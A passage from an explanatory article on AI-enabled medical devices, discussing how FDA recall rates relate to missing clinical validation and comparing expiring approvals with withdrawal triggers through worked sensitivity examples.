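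The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly listed companies. A stock listing can't itself make software fail, but listed companies may sell more complicated machines, or sell them to more hospitals, where users find more faults. Similar differences could explain some of the association with missing validation.

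Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

After adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high when the information was missing as when there was a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with a slightly lower rate. They still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher. Their method also pulls weak associations towards zero, so the true difference could be larger than the estimate. The result was clearer for products combining software with hardware, which had 4.45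 times the recall rate of software alone.

These are associations, and recalls have many causes. Manufacturers have recalled AI devices because of short battery life and scanner noise loud enough to damage hearing, which no accuracy test would detect. A company that monitors its products well may also find more faults and issue more recalls than a careless one. The studies support asking for clinical evidence, but they don't show how many recalls a stricter acceptance test would prevent.

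### Approvals that expire

Lee and colleagues suggest approvals that expire unless the manufacturer provides new data confirming that the device works. The choice between an expiring approval and a withdrawal trigger matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the approval would then end, whereas a withdrawal trigger would leave the device in use until someone showed that it was bad.

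Suppose a clinic requires a sensitivity of 85% and has 60 labelled patients with the disease. If it withdraws software only when the data show at 95% confidence that sensitivity is below 85%, the software has to miss at least 15 patients. If the approval lapses unless the data show that sensitivity is above 85%, the software may miss at most four. The table gives the chance that the software stays in use:

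| Rule | True sensitivity 90% | True sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw if shown to be below 85% | Over 99% | 79% |
| Lapse unless shown to be above 85% | 27% | Under 1% |

With so few cases, the first rule usually keeps bad software and the second usually removes good software. Which mistake is worse depends on what the clinic would use instead. If specialists can take over, letting the approval expire does less harm. If patients would go without screening, removing software with 90% sensitivity may be worse than keeping software with 80% sensitivity.

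More data reduces the problem. With about 280 patients who have the disease, software with 90% sensitivity has an 80% chance of keeping its approval under the stricter rule. A manufacturer could collect that many by combining results from several clinics. The regulator should choose the clinics, because the manufacturer has a reason to pick the ones where its software does best. Each clinic would still need its own withdrawal trigger to catch local faults.
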